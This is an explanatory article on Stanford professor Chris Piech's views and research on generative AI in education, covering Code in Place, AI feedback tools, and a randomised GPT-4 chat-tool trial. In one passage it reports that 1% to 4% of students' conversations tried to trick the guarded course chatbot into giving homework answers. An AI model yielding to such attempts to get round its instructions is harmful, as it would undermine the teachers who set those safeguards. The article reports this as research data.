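# Chris Piech on the promise and risks of generative AI for students

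## Who Chris Piech is and what he argued before ChatGPT

Chris Piech is an associate professor of computer science at Stanford University who studies how people learn to program. His laboratory builds AI tools for students and teachers, but his best-known course relies on people. That course is Code in Place, a free online programming course that he co-created and that has thousands of volunteer teachers. He set out much of his position on AI in education before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly in a magazine essay he wrote with Lisa Einstein and in the education section of a long 2021 Stanford report, which he signed with ten colleagues.

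Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, code or images in answer to a request. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system trained on text. One example is GPT-4, the model behind one version of ChatGPT. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the wider term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, an earlier LLM that users could adapt to a new task just by describing the task in ordinary words.

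### From Nairobi to Code in Place

Piech writes on his Stanford web page that he grew up in Nairobi, Kenya, and moved to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, at twelve. Peterkin writes in *A legacy of learning and teaching*, a Stanford profile, that Piech's American parents taught physics and philosophy abroad. Piech connected his childhood to his work in *How An AI-based “Super Teaching Assistant” Could Revolutionize Learning* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He asked how many people in his Kenyan neighbourhood could have found a professor who knew computer graphics, or anyone to explain the scientific method. He thought then that people should do the teaching wherever they can, and that AI tutoring is for the many places where no teacher is available.

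His research uses machine learning to study human learning. One early product was an algorithm that tracks what learners know from their previous answers, which the language app Duolingo uses. In *AI and the future of human learning* (2025), a podcast from Stanford's education school, Piech said that such systems could at first help only with multiple-choice questions, "which was not the dream". The goal was to understand people as they worked on rich, open problems.

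During the first pandemic lockdown, in spring 2020, Piech and his colleague Mehran Sahami started Code in Place by opening the first half of CS106A, Stanford's introductory programming course, to the public. Stanford staff gave the lectures, and volunteer section leaders each taught about ten learners live for 40 minutes a week. The first run drew 10,000 students from 120 countries and 908 section leaders, as Piech, Sahami and two co-authors wrote in Scientific American's *How We Got More Than 10,000 Students from 120 Countries to Embrace...*. According to Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding*, the totals had reached 50,000 learners and 5,000 section leaders by spring 2025, and Foothill, a Californian community college, had built a for-credit course on the same platform. The article puts the completion rate at 65 percent, compared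 with less than 10 percent for typical massive open online courses. This comparison probably overstates Code in Place's advantage somewhat, since its learners have to apply for a place, while most open courses let anyone enrol with a click.

The course also tests a prediction by Piech and his co-authors that the number of people eager to teach is proportional to the number eager to learn, so that a platform able to match and train them could offer personal teaching "almost without limitation". The prediction has held so far; Piech told Stanford Digital Education that the team has to turn some volunteers away. In the same interview he said that, despite his own work in AI, "I would bet all my chips on human teachers". But the evidence comes from one subject, and from volunteers with a few free hours a week and an internet connection good enough for video calls. It is weaker support for the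 idea that a village school without a physics teacher could find one this way.

### The case against the autonomous tutor

Piech wrote *A Vision of AI for Joyful Education* with Einstein, a science educator and former Peace Corps volunteer in Guinea. Scientific American published it shortly before Code in Place began. Piech lists it under 2019, but the 2021 report dates it to February 2020 and the essay mentions the "autonomous tutors of 2020", so the later date is more likely. The essay opens with Facebook, which set out in 2013 to bring free basic internet access to the world. In Myanmar, according to the UN Human Rights Council, its efforts accelerated hate speech and incited violence in the Rohingya genocide. Piech and Einstein wanted AI researchers to look for such consequences in advance.

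Piech and Einstein criticized what they called the holy grail of the field, the autonomous tutor, an algorithm that monitors a student's progress, infers what the student knows and what motivates them, and adapts the lessons accordingly. Some of their objections were technical. Existing tutors set problems that were easy for an algorithm to interpret, not necessarily ones that learners enjoy. They could not detect motivation, and they held students' attention in the short term without producing lasting gains. An ideal version might be as hard to build as general AI. Most researchers saw these problems as challenges to overcome, but Piech and Einstein questioned whether even a finished autonomous tutor would be desirable, citing three dangers.

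They put the loss of human connection first among the dangers. Students go to school for mentors and company as well as for knowledge, and younger generations already report more loneliness than older ones. The essay cites a study linking adolescent depression to screen time, but this is thin support because a correlation doesn't show whether screen time causes depression or the reverse, and algebra software differs from social media. Their concern about self-regulation, under the same heading, has aged better. Students whose software regulates their attention might never learn to do it themselves, and might struggle later with creative work that comes without instant feedback.

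Their second danger was misuse, in a broad sense. Terrorists could train recruits with effective teaching tools, and a tutor built to show empathy would collect data on children's emotional states that an oppressive government could exploit. Misuse in this sense also includes inequality, because algorithms that learn mostly from privileged students may work badly for everyone else, and a centralised system reduces the number of people who decide what children learn. They added that teaching is a good way to learn, so a system that takes teaching away from local people also takes away some of their learning. Piech later found evidence that teaching helps people learn. In a study he described to Stanford Digital Education, students who tutored their peers scored on average 30 points higher on the final exam than students who took a practice test.

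The third danger was to children's privacy and safety. Young learners cannot meaningfully consent to data collection, and platforms that connect children with strangers attract predators. The essay's example is an online Lego game whose moderators could not remove obscene constructions fast enough. The cost of moderating it while complying with American child-privacy law may have contributed to its closure.

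In the passage most relevant to later arguments about access, the authors wrote that technology executives often pay for screen-free private schools to give their own children "the luxury of human interaction", while poorer students get cheap software. This is in tension with Piech's remark to Stanford HAI in August 2020 that, for students with no teacher, an AI system "could open up a whole world of learning". The two views are compatible as long as AI is used only where students would otherwise have no teacher. But that is hard to guarantee, because a ministry with a tight budget has less reason to keep looking for teachers once a cheap AI tutor exists.

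In place of the autonomous tutor, Piech and Einstein proposed six goals for the field:

1. Use AI to increase the amount and quality of human interaction in learning, for example by taking over some grading so that teachers can teach.
2. Generate inspiring problems that suit local contexts.
3. Give feedback on open-ended work without needing data from huge numbers of students.
4. Follow the process by which a student works, as a piano teacher watches hand positions, and pass what it reveals to the teacher.
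5. Translate educational content, especially into languages with few digital resources.
6. Detect risks to children's safety online.

The first four leave a teacher in charge of the class. The fifth became a separate project, and Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech argued in a later essay that innovation, access and safety require technology to speak all of the world's languages.

### The education section of the 2021 report

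The Stanford report appeared in August 2021, with more than a hundred authors. Its education section has eleven, with Ali Malik listed first and Piech last, so none of the claims that follow can safely be attributed to Piech alone. The section does cite the essay, and a footnote repeats the Myanmar example.

The paper's optimistic case for foundation models in education is that developers can reuse one model for many tasks. Researchers had been building a separate system for each task and collecting its training data from scratch. With a foundation model, developers could adapt the same system to mathematics with textbooks, to programming with public code, or to spoken language with radio archives, and each adaptation would need far less new data. Bommasani and colleagues cite an early case in which such a system graded a Stanford programming midterm as effectively as human teaching assistants.

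The section argues that feedback on open-ended work takes two abilities. The first is knowledge of the subject, which foundation models already supplied to a useful degree. The second is what education researchers call "noticing", or inferring why a student made a mistake. In the section's example, a child answers 26 + 19 with 315, having added the ones (6 + 9 = 15) and the tens (2 + 1 = 3) and written the results side by side. A program that can add correctly can mark 315 wrong, but a teacher needs to know that the child can add single digits and has not grasped carrying.

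The authors admitted that noticing was much less explored. Even in courses with millions of students, they wrote, algorithms trained on labelled examples could "barely understand" the reasoning behind a four-line program. They still called it "an achievable goal", because students in different classrooms go wrong in similar ways and a model might learn the patterns. The obstacle was a lack of data, since instructors mostly keep their written feedback private. Piech was more confident by 2025, when he told the Stanford GSE podcast that systems that could follow misconceptions through complex work were arriving "on the order of this year, perhaps".

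Teaching would also require a grasp of pedagogy, including when to ask a guiding question, which analogy to offer, and how to speak to a ten-year-old as opposed to a physics undergraduate. The authors suggested adapting models on lecture videos and recorded office hours so that they would learn how teachers talk.

The section first lists its concerns. The authors expected AI to increase how much learning a school gets per unit of time or money, and they worried that school authorities might use the gain to "remove human teachers from the loop". They also expected that it would be hard to tell a student's work from a model's. On privacy, they noted that American laws restrict sharing student work, and that it was an open question whether a trained model might leak private data through its weights, the numbers set during training.

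### What changed between the two texts

| Worry | Essay | 2021 education section |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing teachers | Students lose mentors and social skills | Decision makers may cut teachers as productivity rises |
| Inequality | Biased data; richer children keep human teachers | Biased data; the question "who benefits?" |
| Privacy | Children cannot consent; governments may exploit emotional data | Legal limits on sharing student work; models may leak it |
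| Self-regulation | Software manages students' attention for them | No mention |
| Control of the curriculum | Central systems push out local teachers | No mention |
| Predators and violent training | Both discussed | No mention |
| Authorship of student work | No mention | Teachers cannot easily judge a student's contribution |
| Beginners' exercises | No mention | AI may find them trivial |

The most important omission is the worry about the curriculum, because foundation models make it more pressing. They come close to meeting the essay's third goal, feedback without masses of student data, but only by drawing on a huge general collection of text that somebody else has chosen. Two Microsoft researchers, Blodgett and Madaio (2021), raised the point within weeks. *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* criticised the education section and argued that a few large models would homogenise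 teaching. It objected to the section's proposal to learn feedback from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, because the replies are often poor teaching and the culture drives away novices and women. It also objected to the proposed use of Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books, most of them in English. Blodgett and Madaio added that teachers would have little say in a model's design and would encounter it only after the main decisions were final.

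Much of this restates the second danger in Piech's own essay. Blodgett and Madaio went further by questioning the drive for scale itself. They also objected that the section used "understanding" for both students and models, which might lead teachers to trust the software too much. Their case rests largely on the record of earlier technologies, including online courses whose successful students were mostly well educated already. That record is a good reason to doubt grand promises, but it doesn't show whether a given model can work out why a child wrote 315. Researchers can test that directly, whether or not they call the ability "understanding".

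The last two rows of the table are new because the essay treats AI as something a school gives to a student to set problems, watch and respond. By summer 2021 GitHub had released Copilot, an assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3 that writes code for the programmer, and students could get such a tool without their teachers. The eleven authors warned that Copilot or its successors might easily solve many beginners' exercises, which "could undermine the learning experience for novices". The essay's closest concern, about self-regulation, is that software takes over a student's attention, not that it could do the assignment.

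The authors suggested calculators in mathematics and Google Translate in language classes as precedents, since both now coexist with ordinary teaching. The calculator is the more comforting comparison but perhaps the less apt one, because it does the arithmetic and leaves the student to decide what to calculate. Students in a first programming course are mostly there to learn how to work out the steps, and a model that writes the whole program does that for them.

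## AI feedback for students and support for teachers

A model that can write a beginner's program can also comment on one, and Piech has stressed this use of AI more than any other. He had seen the need for it in the first run of Code in Place, a large course. The team could scale instruction and content, he said in an article from Stanford University (2021), "but we couldn't really scale feedback". A volunteer who meets a small group once a week can't also read everything its members write.

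In 2020 Piech told Stanford HAI that an AI system might report to the teacher that "these five students are struggling with this one idea". The article also described a version that would respond to students directly. When he spoke to Stanford GSE in December 2025, he talked mostly about helping teachers. He said a system has to follow students' misconceptions and also put them into words that a teacher can build on. He said that the people who teach for him get a summary of where their students are, and that the team knows who would benefit most from extra help. He ended by saying that "education hasn't always worked for everyone" and that this might be the moment to create a kind that works for more people. His laboratory's studies of feedback measure narrower outcomes, mainly whether students look at the feedback and whether teachers like it.

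Piech proposed dividing teaching work between people and AI in a 2024 interview for the podcast The Future of Everything. According to Stanford Engineering, which produces the podcast, he sees one-on-one teaching as a human strength and consistent grading and feedback as a strength of AI. The host, Russ Altman, re-released the interview in *Best of* (2026). The claim about grading is plausible, since human graders get tired and disagree with each other. But the LLM in the best-documented feedback tool from Piech's laboratory wasn't especially consistent, and a model that consistently misreads a certain kind of solution will repeat the error in every class that uses it.

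### Generative grading

Before that tool, the laboratory had a method that required more work from the teacher. *Generative Grading* (Malik, Wu and colleagues, 2019), with Piech as the last of eight authors, starts from the variety of student work. It estimates that even after a million solutions to a problem, the next one has roughly a 15% chance of being new. Labelling is also slow, and one earlier project took 26 hours to label 800 short programs. Code.org, which provides computer science lessons for schools, had recruited thousands of instructors to label 55,000 solutions, and standard machine learning still performed poorly on them.

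The method therefore uses programs from simulated students. Suppose the task is to print a countdown from 10 to 1. The teacher writes a simulator that chooses, as a student might, whether to use a loop or ten separate print statements, whether the loop counts up or down, and whether it stops in the right place or one step off. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones. The software runs the simulator until it has 100,000 different programs, stores each with the choices that produced it, and trains a neural network to predict the choices from the program. The network can then predict the choices behind a real student's program.

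This design makes it possible to check a prediction by having the simulator follow the predicted choices. If the result matches the student's program exactly, the authors call the prediction provably correct. However, a match proves only that those choices could have led to the program, because two different misunderstandings can produce the same code.

On a Code.org exercise, the system was more accurate than individual human graders. In a classroom test with 176 countdown programs, human graders who used it doubled their accuracy and halved their grading time. But each assignment needs a new simulator. The one for a graphics exercise had 121 decision points, and someone had to look through 200 student solutions before designing it.

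### The style-feedback tool, step by step

LLMs removed the need for a simulator, but also removed the check it provided. In *AI Teaches the Art of Elegant Coding*, Woodrow, Malik and Piech (2024) described a tool that comments on a program's style, meaning how readable and well organised it is. They gave it to more than 8,000 Code in Place students.

A student first has to write a program that passes all the automatic tests of whether it works. Only then can the student ask for style feedback. The tool examines four things:

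- **Names.** GPT-3.5-turbo, an LLM from OpenAI, looks for unclear or misleading names of variables and functions and suggests better ones.
- **Comments.** The same model praises one of the student's explanatory notes, if there are any, and suggests up to two places for more.
- **Constants.** Fixed rules, with no LLM, find unexplained numbers that ought to have a name.
- **Structure.** Fixed rules also flag functions longer than 15 lines and repeated blocks of more than four lines.

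In the paper's example, a student's program converts a weight on Earth to a weight on Mars. The student named a numeric variable "weight_str", which suggests text, and two others "z" and "s". The tool flagged the misleading name and suggested clearer names for all three, along with a comment explaining why the program multiplies by 0.378.

The LLM has to fill in a fixed form, which the software checks and turns into plain text for the student. Some fields exist only to improve the answer. For instance, the designers found that the model was much better at telling good names from bad when it had to give each name a score, which students never saw. They also sent it a list of the values each variable held, because it overlooked some names when given only the code. The process took about five seconds, and the whole deployment cost $90 for just under 56,000 requests. Students had to wait ten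 minutes between requests about the same problem, partly to encourage them to think.

The tool still made mistakes. It sometimes gave "z" or "s" a high score, and it congratulated one student on the comments in a program that had none. Some of the names it suggested were no better than the student's own. Woodrow and colleagues concluded that feedback this variable suits practice better than grading. That limit is sensible, but it weakens the idea that consistency is AI's advantage. In Code in Place, which gives no grades, a bad suggestion wastes some of a student's time and perhaps lowers their confidence, but a beginner may not know which suggestions to ignore.

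To guard against bias, the designers sent the model only the code, with no information about the student. The code itself can still contain clues about the student, such as comments in another language. The designers checked thousands of responses and found no inappropriate or demographically biased content, and an automatic test found no difference in tone between feedback to men and to women. These results are more reassuring about tone than about accuracy.

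### What the trial measured

The team ran a randomised trial, assigning participants by chance to three groups so that later differences between the groups could be traced to how each was treated. The groups differed in when they could see feedback and whether the software prompted them to look at it.

| Group | Feedback | Students | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Previous week's, every Monday | 850 | 7.27% |
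| Real time | Immediate, no prompt | 3,265 | 6.56% |
| Real time with prompt | Immediate, with a prompt once the program worked | 4,195 | 44.69% |

The authors stressed timing, and wrote that students with real-time feedback were five times more likely to view it. Their figures suggest that a prompt pointing students to the feedback accounted for most of the difference. Without a prompt, students used immediate feedback no more than feedback that came days later. No group got a prompt for delayed feedback, so the trial can't show how much speed adds when students are prompted.

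About 7% of students used the feedback when they were left to find it themselves, and a simple notification raised that to nearly half. This partly answers the objection that students ignore such tools. Even so, most of the notified students never used the tool, in a course they had chosen to take. A school can't assume that feedback will reach the students who need it just because the software has produced it.

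The evidence on learning is weaker because it doesn't compare randomly assigned groups. Instructors graded the style of a sample of programs from three assignments, without knowing who had viewed feedback. Among students who got the prompt, those who viewed feedback improved more than those who didn't. But the viewers had been slightly ahead before the tool was available, and students who read optional feedback are probably keener in other ways too. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at students who kept editing after their program worked. Viewers in this group were more likely to edit style, and 79% of the viewers who did so used the tool's suggestions. So students acted on the advice, at least on the assignment they were working on, but this doesn't show whether they would choose better names in a later program without help. Comparing style scores across the three random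 groups would have been a fairer way to approach that question.

### Training models on teachers' preferences

Feedback can be correct but unsuitable for a course, for example because it uses terms that the lecturer hasn't introduced. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech tried to teach a model the preferences of a particular teaching team. They worked in a Stanford probability course over two terms, with about 300 students in each.

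When a teaching assistant graded an answer, the software showed two suggested comments, one from GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, and one from a much smaller model that the team was training. The assistant could choose one, edit it or write a new one. The software did not affect the grade. The team treated a suggestion chosen unchanged as better than the other, and a comment the assistant edited or wrote as better than both. After each assignment, the team trained the small model on these choices, about 1,400 pairs on average, and used the new version for the next assignment.

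The training method is called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a given question and student's answer, let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a comment $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. If $r(y)$ is 2, training has made the comment twice as likely. Let $y_w$ be the comment that the assistant preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost. Training adjusts the model to make the following as large as possible, on average over all pairs:

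$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value rises as the preferred comment becomes more likely than before and the rejected one less likely. $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original.

In a blind test, ten current and former course staff compared comments on three problems. They preferred the trained model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and found neither suitable in 3% of cases. They described the trained model as more specific and encouraging, though sometimes wordy. Its performance is good for a model small enough to train in about seven hours on three graphics processors.

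In actual grading, the assistants wrote their own comments instead of using either model's for 49% to 71% of answers in the four rounds without technical faults. The models' suggestions may not have been good enough, or assistants who had just read an answer may have already known what to say. GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, rated the trained model's comments as correct more often than the teachers' (0.93 against 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the teachers' comments scored twice as high for suggesting improvements, arguably the purpose of feedback (0.32 against 0.16).

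GPT-4o did the hardest part, which was listing observations about the student's work. The small model then turned the list into a comment. Training the small model therefore improved how the system responds, but not the "noticing" described in the 2021 report, which GPT-4o did.

In a modest fairness check, the researchers estimated students' gender from their first names and found no significant link with feedback ratings. They acknowledged that the check leaves out non-binary students and that a system could pass it while treating similar work differently.

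Koutcheme, Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *Aligning Small Language Models for Programming Feedback*, went further towards models that a school could run itself. They trained a model with three billion parameters and tested it in a large online programming course. They used ratings from 53 teaching assistants and an LLM judge to compare it with its untrained version and with larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Training cut the gap in quality between small and large models from over 80 percentage points to 10 on key measures. The small model still missed some problems in students' code, and the researchers thought fuller diagnosis might still need a large one. A local model would ease the worries about student privacy and, to some extent, Blodgett and Madaio's objection that teachers have little say in how a model is designed.

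None of this shows that students learn more. The 2025 study didn't examine how students used the comments, and the 2026 ratings came from teaching assistants and another model. Heickal and Lan (2026) wrote that evidence comparing types of AI feedback in real classrooms was still limited, so they ran a randomised study in a Python course, reported in *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*.

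### Help for teachers, and help from them

Piech mentioned Code.org's AI Teaching Assistant to Stanford GSE as an example of AI helping teachers. The tool helps them grade, which fits the essay's goal of having AI take over some grading. Code.org and Piech's laboratory launched it in April 2024 for a course taught in grades 6 to 10, roughly ages 11 to 16. Piech notes on his web page that it won a Best of STEM award in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

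The evidence behind the launch was thin. *Code.org Launches AI Teaching Assistant For Grades 6-10 In Stanford Partnership*, a post by theodp on the technology site Slashdot, cited an EdWeek report on a pilot with twenty teachers across the United States. It singled out one middle-school teacher who spent less time grading, a gain that helps students only if the teacher spends the saved time on them. A pilot with twenty teachers is large enough to show whether a tool is usable, but too small to show how often it grades wrongly across thousands of classrooms.

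Piech also thinks that people are better than AI at helping students one-on-one. *TeachNow* (Malik, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study he co-wrote, describes a system for providing this help in an online programming course with about 9,000 students and 600 volunteer teachers. When a volunteer has 20 free minutes, they press a button, and the software offers help to a random student who is working on an assignment. The student has 30 seconds to accept before the offer goes to someone else. The two then look at the student's code together over video, though only the student can edit it. The designers let teachers start the sessions partly because they worried that students who can always ask for help may stop trying on their own, a risk that applies at least as much to software that is always available.

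For two weeks, the system offered help only to a random 35% of students. The researchers compared each student who accepted with students who weren't offered help but were online at the same moment, working on the same assignment and equally far through the course. A single session raised retention, the share of students still active, by almost 15%. Students who had a session also completed 40% more of the course than the comparison group, mainly because fewer of them dropped out.

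The true effect is probably smaller. Students accepted only about 24% of offers, so the comparison group must have included many people who would have refused. Those who agreed to a video call with a stranger may have been more committed from the start. The researchers acknowledged this problem but thought it minor, because the two groups had made similar progress before the session. But they had selected the comparison students for similar progress, so the similarity is little evidence that the groups were equally motivated. It would have been safer to compare everyone who got an offer with similar students whom the system had excluded at random.

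The study also didn't include a group helped by AI, so it can't show that people do this job better than AI. But it suggests that human help can grow without taking volunteers away from other teaching, since most volunteers who couldn't find a student went offline. Over the whole course, 102 volunteers tried the system and helped 375 students, about 4% of the class. Students with slow connections could use text chat instead of video, but Malik and colleagues found those sessions less successful, which is a problem for a system meant to reach places with few teachers.

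## What happened when students were offered GPT-4

The feedback tools from Piech's laboratory comment on work a student has already done. A general chatbot can also explain an idea beforehand, or do the work if asked. Host Dan Schwartz recalled on the Stanford GSE podcast that when generative AI arrived, Piech worried that students might lose the motivation to study computer science, and that they might get lazy and let AI do their problem sets. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Code in Place that bears on both worries. Piech is the last of the paper's nine authors, and a conference on large-scale learning published the study in 2025.

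### The offer

In spring 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 8,762 students enrolled in Code in Place, and 5,831 of them finished the first week's assignments. The researchers randomly chose 3,581 of these students to receive a chat tool built on GPT-4 and left the other 2,250 without it. At the start of the fourth week, the chosen students got an email about the tool and a new button on the course home page. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam with five programming problems. Students saw feedback but no score, and the course certificate recorded only that they had attempted the exam.

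The tool looked like ChatGPT, but the researchers had given it instructions intended to stop it from solving the course assignments. Before their first chat, students read a page that said they could ask what a variable was for, but not for the solution to an assignment. The page also warned that depending on GPT could make programming harder to learn, and that GPT's answers were sometimes wrong. Course staff could read every conversation.

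Of the students who got the email, 78% opened it and 15% followed the link. Only 14.2%, or 510 students, used the tool before the exam. Nie and colleagues called these students adopters, and contrasted the low figure with fears that students would overuse LLMs. They also thought the figure was normal for an optional tool in this course, noting that only 7% of students used the style-feedback tool, which was also advertised by email. But the chat tool was on its own page behind a warning, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot is part of the homework. *61A Bot Report* (2024) describes such an assistant in an introductory course at Berkeley. After its launch, requests for homework help on the course forum fell by 75%, and students finished their homework in 25% to 50% less time. Its authors cautioned that faster homework doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

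### Fewer students took the exam

Among students with access to the tool, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of those without it, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9). Homework completion in the sixth week was also 4.6 points lower among students with access (45.2% against 49.8%), although the two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer. Their attendance at the weekly small-group class was lower too, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

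Even if nothing the researchers tested had a real effect, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive more than half the time. To correct for this, they multiplied each p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance alone, by 15. The falls in exam participation and homework remained significant after this correction.

Nie and colleagues were surprised because new features usually make students more active, and similar announcements had done so in earlier experiments in the same course. Using the tool probably explains little of the fall in exam participation. Much of it, and probably most, must have come from students who were offered the tool and never used it. Adopters made up only 14.2% of their group, so if they accounted for the group's whole 4.3-point fall, their own participation would have had to drop by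 30 points. Since 62.4% of adopters took the exam, about 93% would have had to take it without the tool, which is hard to believe in a course where fewer than half of students did.

The researchers looked for clues in how the effect varied between groups:

| Students | Exam participation with the offer | Without the offer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–22 | 39.8% | 41.0% | −1.2 |
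| Aged 23–30 | 40.4% | 46.5% | −6.1 |
| Aged 31–40 | 45.0% | 50.8% | −5.8 |
| Over 40 | 54.5% | 58.2% | −3.7 |
| Little or no coding experience | 43.0% | 45.8% | −2.8 |
| Some experience | 43.8% | 51.4% | −7.6 |
| Most experience | 50.8% | 52.9% | −2.1 |
| Least developed countries | 42.3% | 27.5% | +14.8 |
| Medium development | 44.1% | 45.9% | −1.8 |
| High development | 46.0% | 51.1% | −5.1 |
| Very high development | 43.7% | 49.6% | −5.9 |

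They proposed four explanations, starting with fear for jobs. Almost 47% of students had said in their applications that they wanted to become programmers, and an email about an AI that codes may have made this seem less likely. The falls among people aged 23 to 40 fit this explanation, but that age group was only slightly more likely than the others to want a programming job (49.0% against 43.7%). The authors also noted that, among students with access to the tool, those who wanted such a job took the exam a little less often (43.4% against 44.7%). This is weak evidence, because the same gap might exist among students who never heard of the tool. A better test would compare the effect of the offer on people who wanted a programming job with its effect on people who didn't.

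Distrust of AI would more easily explain why an email alone put people off. Students had told the course team they worried about privacy, reliability and AI's role in society. In a survey of 31 countries at the time, the polling company Ipsos found that 52% of adults were nervous about AI and that trust was generally higher in emerging economies. The offer also did less harm to participation in those economies, but countries differ in many other ways. The researchers varied whether the tool's introductory page stressed its benefits or its risks, and found no difference in later engagement. However, only students who went to the tool saw that page, so the comparison can't show how the email affected everyone else.

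Beginners might also have felt outclassed. Someone who struggles with a loop and hears that an AI can write one easily may stop thinking of themselves as a potential programmer. The study didn't measure this feeling. Participation fell much less among the least experienced students than among those with some experience, even though the least experienced might seem the most vulnerable to feeling outclassed.

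In a survey, only about 2% of students reported using ChatGPT outside the course, though people who had already dropped out may not have answered. This weakens the most optimistic explanation, that students left because ChatGPT taught them better than the course did. That explanation also depends on students first having a productive conversation in the course's own tool, which most never opened.

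None of the four has strong support, and the setting may matter as much as any of them. Nie and colleagues pointed out that Code in Place attracts people who want human teachers and lets them leave without penalty. Discouraged students at a school might keep attending but put in less effort, which attendance figures would not show.

### Did the tool raise scores?

The exam-takers with access to the tool scored 87.0 out of 100 on average, against 86.1 for those without it. The adopters among them scored 88.4. Comparing adopters directly with everyone else would be unfair, because they had attended more classes even before the tool was available. The researchers instead used a method from economics that starts with the effect of the offer on the whole group. If $E_1$ is that effect, $p$ is the share of students who used the tool, and $E_2$ is the average effect on those students, then

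$$E_1 = p \times E_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E_2 = \frac{E_1}{p}.$$

About 318 of the 1,579 exam-takers with access, or roughly 20%, were adopters. The difference in average scores was 0.91 points before rounding. If the offer had no effect on the other 80%, the adopters must have gained about five times that much on average, or about 4.5 points (0.91 divided by 0.20).

The paper's main estimate is higher, at 6.86 points. It includes students who skipped the exam, whose scores the researchers predicted from their backgrounds and earlier activity in the course. The 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 14.13, and the result isn't significant after the correction for multiple tests. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the formula, because the effect of the offer with predicted scores included was 0.67 points, which gives about 4.7 when divided by 14.2%. The paper doesn't explain the gap,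 though the researchers used a more complicated procedure that averaged estimates from different parts of the data.

Both estimates assume that the offer changed scores only by getting students to use the tool. Nie and colleagues found this reasonable, since students who ignored the tool scored about the same as students who never had it (86.6 against 86.1). But the offer also changed who took the exam. For every 100 students who would have taken it without the offer, about 91 took it with the offer. If the missing nine would have averaged about 77, ten points below those who remained, their absence would account for the whole 0.91-point difference. A ten-point gap is quite possible, since the standard deviation of scores was about 20 points.

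The 4.5-point estimate also implies that adopters, who scored 88.4, would have scored about 84 without the tool, less than the students who ignored it. That would be odd, because the adopters had been more active in the course and were much more likely to take the exam. It seems more plausible that the offer discouraged some weaker students and that the tool helped less than the estimate suggests.

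Predicting the missing scores solves this problem only if absent students would have done as well as those with similar records who took part. The prediction model was trained only on students who turned up. Scoring every absent student as zero reverses the result, giving averages of 38.4 with the offer and 41.7 without it. The researchers rightly rejected that method as too harsh, but over half of the students had no score, so a gain of a few points depends heavily on assumptions about absent students. The evidence that the offer reduced participation doesn't depend on those assumptions.

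### Unequal access

In the least developed countries, access to GPT-4 raised exam participation instead of lowering it. These countries, which included Nigeria, Ethiopia, Afghanistan and Haiti, score below 0.55 on the United Nations Human Development Index, a combined measure of health, education and living standards. Among their active students in the trial, 42.3% of the 111 with access to GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5% of the 69 without it.

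This could support Piech's hope that AI would open up learning where teachers are scarce, rather than his essay's warning that poorer children would get software while richer ones kept their teachers. But the groups were small, and the p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.68 after the correction. Only 16 of the 111 students used the tool. Even if all 16 took the exam only because of it, participation would have risen by 14.4 points, slightly less than the observed difference.

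Some of the difference may come from the encouragement of the offer itself, and some is probably chance, because the 27.5% is far below every other group's figure in the table, while the 42.3% is ordinary. The students had an internet connection, enough English for the lectures and a volunteer teacher, so the trial can't show what a chatbot would do for a child who has none of these.

### Over-reliance in other experiments

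Nie and colleagues took the adopters' exam results as a sign that over-reliance "was not a dominant mechanism in our setting". The conversations partly support this. Students mostly asked about concepts and the programming language, and only 1% to 4% of conversations were attempts to trick the tool into giving homework answers. But the trial lasted nine days, and the adopters had little reason to take shortcuts because they were volunteers in an ungraded course, using a tool with safeguards while staff monitored them. A 2025 study of college students, summarised by Stanford Teaching Commons, found that when students wanted help with a problem, about half the time they entered it into a chatbot and asked for the solution.

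In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice, either as an ordinary chatbot or as a tutor with safeguards, and compared them with students who had no AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions.

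The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, and the guarded tutor raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the later test than students who had practised alone, KQED reported in *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

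The Code in Place tool was closer to the guarded tutor, so the absence of obvious harm there is consistent with the Turkish result, but it doesn't show that an unguarded chatbot is safe. In Turkey, practice grades more than doubled without any improvement on the test, so successful practice with a chatbot is poor evidence of learning.

Unrestricted AI doesn't always do harm, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 students at Middlebury College, an American liberal arts college, in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some could use any AI tool, and the others could use none. All then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

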